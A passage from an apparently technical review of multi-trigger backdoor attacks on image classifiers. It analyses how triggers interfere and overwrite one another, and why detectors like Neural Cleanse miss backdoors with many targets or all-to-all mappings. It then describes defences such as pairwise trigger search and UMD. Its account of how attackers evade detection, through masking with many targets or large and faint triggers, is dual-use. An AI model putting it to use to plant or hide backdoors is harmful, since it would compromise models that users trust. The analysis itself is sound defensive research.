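The triggers may even strengthen one another in the all-to-all attack. At a total rate of 1 per cent, the BadNets patch had about five images per class pair and an ASR of 65.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues' white square, the only trigger in its model, had ten images per pair and an ASR of 43.8 per cent. Perhaps all ten triggers can share the part of the network that shifts the label, so the network only has to learn a separate detector for each. But the 65.5 per cent average includes two pre-trained transformers, which could also explain the difference.

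The triggers coexisted less well on the 20 ImageNet classes. At a total rate of 10 per cent with one target, BadNets had an average ASR of 94.1 per cent, but Trojan had only 31.3 per cent. At 1 per cent, BadNets fell to 7.8 per cent, while the blended pattern still reached 65.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that triggers covering the whole picture work better on large images. Without single-trigger runs on the same photographs, we can't tell whether the other triggers lowered Trojan's ASR or whether it would have failed alone.

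### Experiments where triggers ruined one another

Two earlier papers found that triggers poisoned into the same dataset ruin one another. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, simulated several attackers who contribute to one training set without coordinating. Each attacker's trigger consists of randomly coloured pixels scattered over the image, not a compact patch. In one CIFAR-10 test, all the attackers chose the target "bird":

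| Attackers | ASR of each attacker (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 45.3, 49.4 |
| 3 | 21.6, 26.7, 38.3 |
| 4 | 14.1, 13.3, 13.3, 11.6 |
| 5 | 10.0, 3.3, 16.7, 18.3, 15.0 |

Each of the five triggers had an ASR of at least 85 per cent when it was the only one.

A shortage of poisoned examples is unlikely to explain the drop. Together, the attackers supply 60 per cent of the data and poison a fifth of that share, so each of five attackers poisons about 2.4 per cent of the dataset. The ten triggers in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* coexisted with 1 per cent each. Confusion between triggers can't explain the drop either, because all the triggers had the same target class.

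When all five attackers raised their poison rate to 90 per cent, the ASRs were between 6.7 and 8.3 per cent. More than half of the training images would then have had a trigger and the label "bird". A network that classified every image with strange pixels as "bird" would have scored close to 100 per cent, yet this one did worse than random guessing. Competition between triggers doesn't easily explain this result. It may come from the set-up, such as how the random patterns were generated for training and testing.

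Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, tested up to 100 attackers, again with random pixels. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 89.8 per cent with one attacker to an average of 12.1 per cent with 100. On MNIST, it fell from 100 to 27.5 per cent. They argue that a network can learn only a few of the attackers' rules, so with enough attackers, a stamped image gets an essentially random label.

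Their experiment changes both the number of triggers and the amount of data behind each one, since each of the 100 attackers contributes a hundredth of the data that the single attacker did. The large number of triggers can't be the whole explanation, because Schneider and colleagues' network learned 2,000 random patches almost perfectly from six images each. But those patches were compact grids in a fixed corner, and triggers made of scattered pixels may be much harder to tell apart.

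### Similar patches with different targets

The clearest sign of interference in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* is the low attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets and Adv, an altered copy of BadNets. With random targets and a total poison rate of 10 per cent, BadNets had an ASR of 51.6 per cent and Adv had 41.8 per cent, while the other eight triggers all reached at least 88 per cent.

The two figures add up to about 93 per cent, as we would expect if the network can't distinguish the patches and they have different targets. When either patch appears, the network would sometimes output the target of BadNets and sometimes the target of Adv, so a higher ASR for one would mean a lower ASR for the other. The same happens when an attacker gives one trigger two targets. This explanation is an inference from the figures. The researchers suggest only that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns,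 but that doesn't explain why Trojan, which is also a fixed pattern, had an ASR of 99.7 per cent.

Two further results support the inference. The sum was similar in all four networks, from 90.7 per cent in ResNet-18 to 95.8 per cent in MobileNet-V2, and the problem disappeared when the two patches shared a target, as the next table shows.

| Total poison rate | One target: BadNets | One target: Adv | Random targets: BadNets | Random targets: Adv | Sum, random targets |
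|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 41.8 | 93.4 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 52.8 | 38.9 | 91.7 |
| 0.5 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 18.3 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| 0.2 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 13.5 | 45.7 |

At poisoning rates of 10 and 1 per cent, the network detected both patches reliably and failed only when it had to distinguish them. Ten times as many poisoned images made almost no difference, so attackers can't solve this by poisoning more data. At 0.2 per cent, the sum is close to the ASR of either patch in the one-target attack, which is consistent with this explanation. The result at 0.5 per cent fits less well, because the network recognised both patches more than 90 per cent of the time when they shared a target, but the sum with random targets was only 59.6 per cent. Perhaps the conflicting labels also slowed learning when examples were scarce.

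The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. BadNets had an ASR of 91.5 per cent there with random targets, so interference from another trigger didn't halve its success rate. The reported results cover five triggers and leave out Adv. If Adv was also absent from the training data, that would explain the difference, but according to the experiment's description, the dataset contained all ten triggers. In that case, the BadNets and Adv patches may have been assigned the same target, or the network may have distinguished them more easily in larger images.

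One could test this explanation directly by counting which labels the network gives to the stamped images on which the attack fails. If the explanation is right, most failed BadNets images should get Adv's target label, and vice versa.

### Later triggers can overwrite earlier ones

When a model learns triggers in sequence, even very different ones can interfere with one another. In the sequential experiment on CIFAR-10, the one-pixel trigger had an ASR of 91.9 per cent right after the ResNet-18 learned it. Training on BadNets reduced this to 41.0 per cent, and training on Trojan reduced it to 2.5 per cent. Almost all the triggers showed the same decline.

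Some of this loss could be ordinary forgetting. Networks tend to lose skills that their current training data don't require, so the trigger might have faded even if the later images had all been clean. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a new backdoor causes more loss than forgetting alone. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a warping trigger that leads to class 1, then continued training with a pixel-pattern trigger that leads to class 0. The warping trigger's ASR fell steadily, and clearly more than when they continued training without a new backdoor.

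They explain this by where stamped images fall in the network's feature space. Triggers don't occur in ordinary images, so different triggers tend to produce features in the same unusual region. If a new trigger has a different target, the network relabels the whole region, including the part the old trigger uses. With parallel poisoning, the training data contain both triggers, so the network has to divide the region between them. With sequential poisoning, the later data don't penalise the network for relabelling all of it.

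Li and colleagues provide a larger test of this effect with a detector for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The server plants a harmless backdoor of its own before sending out the model. It then rejects any returned copy in which that backdoor works less than 5 per cent of the time, because a participant who trained in a different backdoor has probably overwritten it. In tests on three datasets with one attacker using a fixed patch, training on the patch weakened the server's backdoor enough for the detector to catch more than 95 per cent of malicious updates. The detector wrongly rejected fewer than 10.5 per cent of honest ones.

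Triggers with the same target behave differently. Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, first trained a ResNet-18 to misclassify cars in front of vertically striped walls, so the trigger was part of the scene. They then added a pixel-pattern backdoor with the same target, which helped to preserve the first one. With both triggers, the network learns to give the shared region the same label.

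Li and Dai saw this only after they corrected for batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale each layer's activations with running averages from the training data. New poisoned images change these averages, so an older backdoor can seem to disappear even though the weights that produce it are intact. Restoring the old averages before testing shows whether the backdoor itself is gone.

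This makes the ten-trigger result harder to interpret. The researchers don't state which labelling rule they used in the sequential test or describe a correction for batch normalisation. If all the triggers had the same target, then according to Li and Dai, the one-pixel trigger should have survived better. Its collapse could then come from shifted batch-normalisation averages or from the network forgetting a weak trigger. If the targets differed, the collapse fits what Li and colleagues found.

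In the formula for sequential poisoning, each new training set keeps the poisoned images from the previous stage. If every stage did this, the network would end up training on the same mixture as in the parallel attack, where the one-pixel trigger had an ASR of 94.5 per cent on this network with one target. The fall to 2.5 per cent would be easier to explain if each stage used only the newest trigger's images.

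Work from 2026 on other kinds of model also finds that later backdoors can damage earlier ones, though not always. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) studies text-to-image models. Six attackers modified the same model in turn, each with a different method. With existing methods, the first backdoor often became unstable, but *Hydra*, the paper's own attack, preserved its first backdoor better.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar test on agents built from language models. The researchers installed two to four backdoors together, then trained in an unrelated one. Backdoors installed together survived this later training more often than those installed alone, but most of the additional survivors were weakened or redirected. The same later training could also have opposite effects on two backdoors in the same model. Neither experiment involves patches, so they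 only suggest what to test in classifiers.

### What the cross-activation matrix can tell us

The evidence for cross-activation comes from the same sequential experiment. After each stage, the researchers tested the model with all the triggers and put the ASRs in a matrix. In its top left corner, each row is a stage of training and each column a trigger used for testing:

| Last trigger trained | Tested with OnePixel | Tested with BadNets | Tested with Trojan |
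|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel | 91.9 | cross-activation | cross-activation |
| BadNets | 41.0 | newest trigger | cross-activation |
| Trojan | 2.5 | survival | newest trigger |

Cells on the diagonal show how well the network learned its newest trigger. Cells below the diagonal show how well each earlier trigger still works. Cells above it show how the network responds to triggers it hasn't trained on yet, so a high value means an existing backdoor also reacts to a new trigger.

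According to the researchers, the Trojan, Blend and Dynamic triggers each activate the BadNets backdoor 100 per cent of the time, Adv 56 per cent, Smooth 45 per cent and Nash 38.5 per cent. Trojan activates the Dynamic backdoor 93.7 per cent of the time, and Dynamic activates the Trojan backdoor 79.2 per cent. The researchers suspect that similar pixel patterns cause this, and note that Trojan and Dynamic are both optimised triggers.

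The BadNets figures don't fit that explanation well. Blend has a much higher figure than Adv, although Adv is an altered copy of the checkerboard and Blend is a whole-image pattern that looks nothing like a checkerboard. The figures make more sense as a record of how well the BadNets patch still worked after each round of training. It stayed at 100 per cent after training on Trojan and Blend, fell to 56 after Adv and 45 after Smooth, and returned to 100 after Dynamic. The researchers also describe the rise from 45 to 100 per cent this way. At least some of the reported cross-activation may therefore be survival or recovery of the original trigger.

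A shared target label would make cross-activation look stronger than it is. Suppose the yellow sticker and the flower both have the target label Speed limit, and a network trained only on the flower labels a stop sign with the yellow sticker as Speed limit. The ASR is the same whether the network misidentified the sticker as the flower or learned to label any sign with something unusual on it as Speed limit.

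Giving each trigger a separate target would distinguish these cases. If the flower's target were Keep right and the network responded to the sticker as it does to the flower, it would output Keep right. The usual ASR for the sticker would then be low, because its intended label is Speed limit. The many high values in the matrix therefore suggest that the triggers shared a target, or at least a labelling rule. Testing each model with a patch absent from all training stages would be a useful control. If that patch also had a high ASR, the network would be reacting to unusual patterns in general.

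There are good reasons to think that real cross-activation exists. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) splits a classifier into a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into internal features, and a final part g, which turns the features into a class. The original trigger moves the features of most images into a backdoor region:

`φ(T(x)) lies in R_t, and g(z) = t for every z in R_t`

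Here T(x) is the stamped image, t is the target class and R_t is the region. The final part receives only the features, so any other pattern that moves the features into R_t gives the same result, even if it looks quite different from the original patch. The paper describes a feature-guided search for these alternative triggers. Their existence means a backdoor can have more than one trigger, but it doesn't mean that another attacker's patch will happen to be one of them.

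Patch A can activate patch B's backdoor more effectively than patch B activates patch A's. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) reports this asymmetry between patches of different sizes on 100 ImageNet classes, in experiments that combine the weights of several models.

### Several triggers blended into one

A hybrid attack adds its triggers one at a time. Each step keeps 75 per cent of the image so far and adds 25 per cent of the next trigger:

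`x_k = 0.25 * trigger_k + 0.75 * x_(k-1)`

After four steps, the last trigger makes up 25 per cent of the mixture, the third 19, the second 14 and the first 11. The original image accounts for the remaining 32 per cent.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a hybrid trigger combined BadNets, Dynamic, Nash and WaNet, all with one target. The hybrid had an ASR of at least 90 per cent. Some of its parts also worked alone, although the network had never trained on them separately. Nash reached 96.7 per cent and WaNet 45.8 per cent within the first 20 epochs, but they had dropped to 52.9 and 21.4 per cent by the end of training. For a while, the network also responded to Blend and SIG, which weren't part of the hybrid. It seems to have learned a broad rule at first and then narrowed it to the complete hybrid.

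The paper says that the stacking order has little effect on the ASR, but elsewhere reports that later triggers can damage earlier ones, as the shrinking weights would suggest. It is also inconsistent about Dynamic, which it describes as a poor component in one place and as the most robust in another.

### Three possible causes

The researchers offer three preliminary explanations for how triggers interact, none of which they have tested directly.

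At a total poison rate of 0.5 per cent with one target, BadNets and Dynamic had ASRs of 96.4 and 97.9 per cent, against 17.6 for Nash and 23.2 for WaNet. One possible explanation is that strong, visible triggers such as BadNets and Dynamic drive most of the weight changes in training and keep the model from learning fainter ones such as Nash and WaNet. But faint triggers may simply need more examples, with or without competition, since Nash and WaNet both reached 98 per cent alongside the same strong triggers at a poison rate of 10 per cent. Showing that strong triggers dominate would require training a model on each faint trigger alone, with the same small number of images.

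Another explanation is that triggers share internal features, so training on one changes the response to another. The confusion between BadNets and Adv fits this explanation well. The researchers projected the features of stamped images onto two dimensions. With one target or random targets, images with different triggers formed separate clusters, which would help the triggers coexist. With all-to-all labels, they found no meaningful clusters, which is unsurprising because the network then has to separate stamped images by their true class as well as detect the trigger.

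The last is that an overwritten trigger leaves traces in the weights, and training on a similar trigger can revive it. The recovery of BadNets from 45 to 100 per cent after training on Dynamic could be an example. But if the two triggers share a target, training on Dynamic might be enough by itself to make the network assign images with the BadNets patch to that target. Training a fresh network on Dynamic alone and testing it with the BadNets patch would help settle this. An ASR near 100 per cent would mean that the recovery needs no traces, while a much lower one would support the idea that the old backdoor had survived in the weights.

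## Why do detectors that expect one target class miss these backdoors?

A user who downloads a trained classifier has no poisoned images to examine, but can test the model. One test, trigger inversion, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model output a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that class may be the target of a backdoor.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a detector that researchers still use as a standard test, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). The detector assumes that the trigger sends images from every other class to the target, and that most classes have no backdoor. An all-to-all attack breaks the first assumption, and an attack with one trigger for each of many targets breaks the second.

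### How Neural Cleanse works

The defender needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images. Neural Cleanse treats each class t in turn as a possible target. It stamps the clean images as an attacker would and adjusts the mask m and the patch p to minimise:

`loss(t, f(T(x))) + λ * |m|`

Here f(T(x)) is the model's output for a stamped image, and the loss is small when that output is class t. The mask values can be any number from 0 to 1, so the search can change them gradually. Their sum, |m|, measures the size of the pattern, and it equals the number of covered pixels when every mask value is 0 or 1.

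The first term favours a pattern that moves images to class t, and the second favours a small pattern. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ, which balances the two terms, during the search so that the pattern succeeds on more than 99 per cent of the images.

Repeating the search for all K classes gives K sizes, s_1 to s_K. The detector then measures how unusual each one is:

`M = median(s_1, ..., s_K)`

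`MAD = median(|s_1 - M|, ..., |s_K - M|)`

`anomaly index of class i = |s_i - M| / (1.4826 * MAD)`

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Medians are useful here because a few extreme values hardly move them. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median, since an unusually large pattern only means that the class is hard to reach.

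The method makes sense when there is a single target class. If a white square of 4 by 4 pixels sends every traffic sign to class t, the search for class t never has to use more than 16 pixels. For a class without a backdoor, the pattern has to outweigh the rest of the picture, which usually takes more pixels. On the German traffic signs, the search recovered a pattern of size 14.71 in the same place as the attacker's 16-pixel square. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models with one target each, and all had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2.

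The 95 per cent figure associated with the threshold of 2 is the share of values from a normal distribution that fall within two standard deviations of the mean. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) wrongly treats it as the probability of a backdoor, stating that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95 per cent likely to be backdoored. That probability also depends on how common backdoors are.

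The detector also tests many classes at once, which raises the chance of a false alarm. About 2.3 per cent of normally distributed values fall more than two standard deviations below the median. If the sizes were independent and normally distributed, a clean model with ten classes would have about a 21 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a model with 43 classes about 63 per cent. Real sizes may not follow this distribution, and Wang and colleagues' clean models had fewer false alarms than this calculation predicts. In their backdoored YouTube face model, however, the detector flagged 23 clean classes along with the true target.

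### Many small triggers hide one another

The anomaly index compares each class with the other classes in the same model. If many classes have backdoors, a small pattern is no longer unusual, an effect statisticians call masking.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and one backdoor, and the search finds patterns of these sizes:

20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120

The median is 97.5. The distances from it have a median of 12.5, so the scaled MAD is about 18.5. The smallest pattern lies 77.5 below the median, so its index is about 4.2 and the detector flags it.

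Now suppose five classes have backdoors:

18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120

The median is 61, in the gap between the two groups. Every class is now far from the median, so the MAD rises to 42.5 and the scaled MAD to about 63. The smallest pattern has an index of about 0.7, so the detector flags nothing, even though the two groups are easy to see in the list.

The change is abrupt in this example. If only four classes had backdoors and the fifth size were 95 instead of 22, the smallest pattern would still have an index of about 2.7. If a sixth class had a backdoor and a pattern of size 23, the four clean classes would become the outliers, with indices of about 14 to 16. Neural Cleanse would not flag them because their patterns are larger than the median.

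Wang and colleagues knew about this weakness. They assumed that an attacker would avoid planting many backdoors for fear of detection, then tested what happens when an attacker does so anyway. They gave each target its own patch, with colour patterns that didn't overlap, and increased the number of targets:

| Dataset | Classes | Most backdoored classes the detector could handle | Share of classes |
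|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

The detector failed well before half the classes had backdoors. A likely reason is that the patterns for clean classes vary more in size than in the example above, so the MAD is larger from the start. The figure for YouTube faces also somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because some of the 375 triggers probably didn't work well. The average attack success rate there dropped noticeably once more than about 200 classes had backdoors.

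Only the comparison between classes failed, because on the traffic signs the search still found a smaller pattern for every backdoored class than for any clean one, and the patterns looked like the attacker's patches. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the patterns by eye, or assume that every class has a backdoor and repair them all. When all 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors, retraining on images that carried the recovered patterns but kept their true labels reduced the average ASR to 2.83 per cent.

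### The same triggers with one target and with 43

The clearest evidence of masking comes from an experiment that changes the number of targets but not the kind of trigger. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Li, Xue and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with four kinds of trigger. One hides a repeated word, "Apple", in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where a change is too small to see. The other three are optimised noise patterns, two that spread faint changes over the image and one that changes only 16 pixels.

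In the first test, the noise triggers had a single target, class 28. In the second, each of the 43 classes had a separate trigger. In the third, the trigger worked on only one class pair, from class 4 to class 7.

| Trigger | One target (28): classes flagged | 43 targets: highest index | One class pair (4 to 7): classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | not tested | 1.37 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Faint noise, limited in total strength | 28 | 1.80 | 0, 1, 2 |
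| Noise in 16 pixels | 0, 28 | 1.22 | 0, 1 |
| Faint noise, limited at each pixel | 11, 28 | 1.57 | 0, 1, 2 |

Neural Cleanse found the right class every time when the backdoor had one target, with at most one false alarm, but it flagged nothing when there were 43 targets. The clearest example is the 16-pixel trigger, which is the closest to a patch. The search could recover this trigger when it had a single target, but the model with 43 such triggers had the lowest anomaly index of the four.

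The attack with hidden text had an average ASR of 90.96 per cent over the 43 targets, and clean accuracy was 92.35 per cent. The failure to detect it is weaker evidence of masking, because there is no single-target result for comparison and a pattern spread over the lowest bits of the whole image is hard to describe with a small mask.

The last column shows a different failure. The true target was class 7, but the detector flagged two or three of the same wrong classes for every trigger. Those classes may be easy to reach in this classifier even without a backdoor.

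### The colour-channel attack

Neural Cleanse can also flag a model but give the defender the wrong answer. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* tests it on the attack that hides text in the red, green or blue channel, with a different target class for each channel.

In a test on ten Tiny-ImageNet classes, the true targets were classes 0, 1 and 2, but Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 2 and 7. The patterns it recovered for classes 0 and 2 looked nothing like the real triggers. A defender who repaired only the flagged classes would have left the attacker at least one working target, class 1.

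Two correct classes out of three is also weak evidence that the search found the backdoors. Picking three of the ten classes at random would give at least two correct ones about 18 per cent of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged nothing. The highest index was 1.65 for the attack with three targets, 0.81 for the version that needs text in all three channels, and 1.32 for a clean model.

Masking may have contributed, because three of the ten classes had backdoors, which is the most that Neural Cleanse could handle on MNIST. But the search may also have been unsuitable, because the hidden text changes a single colour channel across much of the image, while the detector's mask applies equally to all three channels and is supposed to stay small. Without a single-target version of the attack, the experiment can't separate these two explanations. Marksman's evasion of Neural Cleanse is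 also hard to attribute, because the attack combines many targets with faint patterns over the whole image.

### Several triggers for one target

When several triggers share one target, a detector can still flag the target class, because only that class has an unusually small pattern. But the search returns one pattern per class, so a defender who removes the trigger it finds may leave the others in place.

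Wang and colleagues tested this with nine white squares on the traffic signs, at the corners, edges and centre of the image. All nine triggers had the same target class, and each had an ASR above 90 per cent. As they expected, one round of detection and repair removed only one trigger. After three rounds, the ASR of all nine was below 5 per cent. The same procedure reduced the ASR of every trigger to below 1 per cent on MNIST, 5 per cent on YouTube faces and 4 per cent on PubFig.

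Three rounds of repair were enough for nine triggers, so some rounds must have weakened more than one trigger. The squares differed only in position, so the network may have used the same filters to detect them all. Patches that look different might need more rounds.

### Why an all-to-all trigger doesn't look small

In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, but the search finds no small pattern for any of them. This differs from the masking that occurs with 43 separate triggers, where the search finds a small pattern for every class.

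Take the yellow sticker that shifts each of the four traffic signs to the next. To test whether Speed limit is a target, Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that moves the other three signs to it. The sticker does this for only one of them:

| Sign | Class the search needs | Class the sticker produces |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| No entry | Speed limit | Keep right |
| Keep right | Speed limit | Stop |

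The sticker moves a third of the images to Speed limit, but the search requires a trigger to move more than 99 per cent. The same is true for the other three targets. With ten classes, the sticker would move one source class out of nine to each target, or about 11 per cent of the images. With 43 classes, it would move about 2.4 per cent.

Including the sticker in a larger pattern doesn't help either. On a no-entry sign, the sticker raises the score for Keep right, so the rest of the pattern would have to outweigh that score instead of the one for No entry. The search therefore finds patterns of roughly the same size as it would in a clean model. If the sizes for ten classes ran from 80 to 125 in steps of 5, the smallest would have an index of about 1.2.

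The argument also applies when one trigger has only two target classes instead of a different target for every class. If each target receives a large share of the source classes, the trigger can't move nearly all images to either one.

Experiments by Xiang and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained 20 classifiers for each attack on each dataset, half with a patch and half with a faint X-shaped pattern. Their all-to-all attacks used a random one-to-one mapping instead of the next-class rule. The table shows how many classifiers Neural Cleanse flagged, in per cent:

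| Dataset | All-to-one | All-to-all | Clean classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 30 | 40 |
| German traffic signs | 85 | 35 | 10 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged a larger share of clean classifiers than of classifiers with all-to-all backdoors, so an alarm was no evidence of an all-to-all backdoor. It did somewhat better on the traffic signs, though that test included only ten clean classifiers. It also missed nearly half of the ordinary all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, so having several target classes doesn't explain all of its misses.

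### Using a fixed size limit

A detector can avoid masking by comparing the size of each class's pattern to a fixed limit. In the example with five backdoors, a limit of 40 would flag all five and none of the clean classes.

The limit on pattern size has to suit the size of the images. Across Wang and colleagues' six single-target models, the recovered patterns ranged in size from 12 on MNIST to about 574 on a face classifier with much larger images. As a share of the image, they ranged only from about 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, so a limit of 2 per cent would have caught all six.

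But an attacker who knows the limit can use a larger trigger. On the traffic signs, once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19 per cent of the image, the recovered pattern was about as large as those for clean classes, so no size limit could have separated them. People would probably notice such a large square, but they may not notice a reflection or a faint pattern over the whole image. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that triggers like these can escape a size limit even if the search recovers them correctly.

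Clean classes can have effective patterns too. Lukas and Kerschbaum ran Neural Cleanse on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and got a pattern that resembled an aeroplane. It made the model classify almost every image as an aeroplane, although the attacker had planted no backdoor for that class. The pattern was a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a model misclassify nearly any image, even without a backdoor.

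In larger images, such patterns can prevent the detector from identifying the true target. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which presents an attack on vision transformers, tests Neural Cleanse on ImageNet. For every class scanned, the detector found a pattern that caused nearly all images to be classified as that class. The five classes it ranked as most suspicious didn't include the true target, and even their masks covered about 53 per cent of the pixels. Restricting the mask to a small, realistic area didn't help, because the resulting patterns no longer worked.

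A size limit also does nothing against an all-to-all attack, where the search finds no small pattern for any class.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

A clean model trained for the same task would show how large the patterns normally are. If its classes needed patterns of about 100 pixels, classes in the suspect model that needed only about 20 would be obvious, even if there were five or more of them.

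The defender rarely has a clean model for comparison. Li and colleagues argue that the user has only the classifier under inspection, and Xiang and colleagues add that a user with a trustworthy clean classifier could use that one instead. The comparison also has to use the trigger sizes themselves, because the anomaly index discards the relevant information. In the colour-channel experiment, one backdoored model had a higher index than the clean model and the other had a lower one.

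Lukas and Kerschbaum make a substitute by repairing a copy of the suspect model with a small set of trusted images. For each class, they search for a pattern that makes the original output that class while the repaired copy still classifies correctly. The two models are otherwise so similar that natural patterns, like the aeroplane, should work on both. A pattern that works only on the original is more likely to come from a backdoor. The score for each class depends on how differently the two models respond.

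This should also prevent masking, because the method compares each class with the same class in the repaired copy rather than ranking the classes against one another. That is an inference, since Lukas and Kerschbaum tested only attacks with one target class. The method also depends on the repair removing the backdoor, because otherwise both copies will respond to the trigger in the same way. It still looks for one pattern that moves images of all classes to the same target, so it should miss an all-to-all trigger, which moves images of different classes to different targets.

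### Searching each class pair

A defender can search for an all-to-all trigger using images from one source class at a time. When the images are all stop signs, the yellow sticker makes the classifier predict Speed limit nearly every time, so the search for that source-target pair needs to change no more pixels than the sticker covers.

Wang and colleagues proposed this change to the detector for triggers that work only on certain source classes. They planted a backdoor for one class pair in an MNIST model, and the modified detector found it. They left a fuller evaluation to future work.

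A classifier with ten classes has 90 pairs of source and target classes. An all-to-all attack uses ten of them, so the small patterns are a clear minority and the anomaly index can work again. But searching by pair doesn't prevent masking when each target has its own patch. With patches for five targets, 45 of the 90 pairs have small patterns, and with patches for all ten, every pair does.

Searching every pair of source and target classes takes much longer than searching each target class once. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. At the same speed, searching the model's roughly 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing groups of source classes and then splitting them could reduce the increase in computing time from a factor of K, the number of classes,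 to a factor of log K, but they didn't test this.

False alarms are a more serious problem than computing time. A pattern that only has to turn trucks into cars can be much smaller than one that has to turn everything into a car. For some pairs of classes, a small pattern is therefore enough to make even a clean model mistake one class for the other, which Xiang and colleagues call an intrinsic backdoor.

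The researchers measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by applying a MAD-based test directly to the pattern sizes of all 90 pairs. The triggers were faint patterns over the whole image. The test flagged all 40 backdoored classifiers, which each had between two and ten backdoored pairs. It also flagged all ten clean classifiers, although they had set it to allow false alarms in only 5 per cent of cases.

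Part of the problem is the number of comparisons. With a fixed threshold of 2 and independent, normally distributed sizes, a clean model with 90 pairs would have about an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A clean traffic-sign model, with 1,806 pairs, would have about 41 false alarms on average. A defender can raise the threshold as the number of pairs grows, but Xiang and colleagues found that changing the confidence level didn't solve the problem. Some pairs in clean models really do have unusually small patterns, so a detector that uses only size can't distinguish them from pairs an attacker chose. Their detector, UMD, therefore also checks whether a pattern found for one pair works on other pairs.

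## Which detectors can find several targets or class pairs?

UMD, which Xiang and colleagues designed to detect single-trigger attacks, relies on such attacks using the same trigger for every class pair. In an all-to-all attack, for example, the sticker that makes the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs also makes it label speed-limit signs as no-entry signs. By contrast, a pattern that only exploits the resemblance between trucks and cars shouldn't also make a classifier label frogs as horses.

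### How UMD works

The defender needs the model and a few clean images of each class, but doesn't need training data, a clean model for comparison, or the number of class pairs the attacker chose.

UMD first inverts a trigger for every class pair. It runs one search for a small patch, using 20 images per class, and another for a faint pattern over the whole image, using 10. It flags the model if either search leads to an alarm. Each inverted trigger has to work on 90 per cent of the source images, compared with 99 per cent for Neural Cleanse. An all-to-all trigger rarely works more often than the classifier recognises the object, so a stricter requirement could rule out the attacker's own patch.

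The next step measures how well the trigger inverted for one pair works on another. For pairs a and b, where b has source class s_b and target class t_b, the transfer is:

`T(a, b) = 1 - E[loss(t_b, f(δ_a(X)))]`

Here X is an image from class s_b, and δ_a(X) is the same image with the trigger inverted for pair a. The loss is 0 if the model outputs t_b and 1 otherwise, and E is the average over the images. T(a, b) is therefore the share of images from s_b that the model classifies as t_b when this trigger is added.

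Take a classifier with only three signs, in which the sticker turns Stop into Speed limit, Speed limit into No entry, and No entry into Stop. There are six class pairs, and the attacker uses three of them. The table gives invented transfer values for the triggers inverted for those three:

| Trigger inverted for | Stop to Speed limit | Speed limit to No entry | No entry to Stop | Stop to No entry | Speed limit to Stop | No entry to Speed limit |
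|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop to Speed limit | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Speed limit to No entry | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No entry to Stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three searches found a trigger close to the sticker, so each trigger also works on the attacker's other two pairs. The triggers fail on the reverse pairs because the sticker sends those images to classes other than the pair's target.

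UMD then looks for a set A of class pairs that maximises:

`H(A) = (lowest average transfer between one pair in A and the others in A) - (highest average transfer from A to any one pair outside A)`

The first term averages transfer in both directions. No two pairs in A may have the same source class, since one trigger can't send a class to two targets. For the attacker's three pairs, H is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. If A held only two of them, the third would be outside A with an average transfer of 0.9, and H would be 0. Without the second term, UMD would tend to pick only the two pairs with the highest transfer and miss the rest.

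Checking every possible set would take too long, so UMD starts with the two pairs that have the highest transfer. It then adds pairs one at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the highest H, and keeps the best set it finds.

This search always returns a set, even for a clean model, so the last step tests whether the triggers in the set are unusually small:

`r = (median of 1/size in A - median of 1/size outside A) / (1.4826 * MAD outside A)`

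The MAD applies to 1/size, so the smallest triggers have the largest values. If the three triggers in the example are 9, 10 and 11 pixels in size and the others are 40, 50 and 60, r is about 16.

The formula differs from Neural Cleanse's anomaly index in two ways. The pairs in A don't affect the MAD, so they can't mask themselves. The formula also uses the median of A to compute r, so a single pair with a naturally small pattern can't cause an alarm.

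UMD flags the model if r exceeds a threshold that grows with the number N of pairs outside A:

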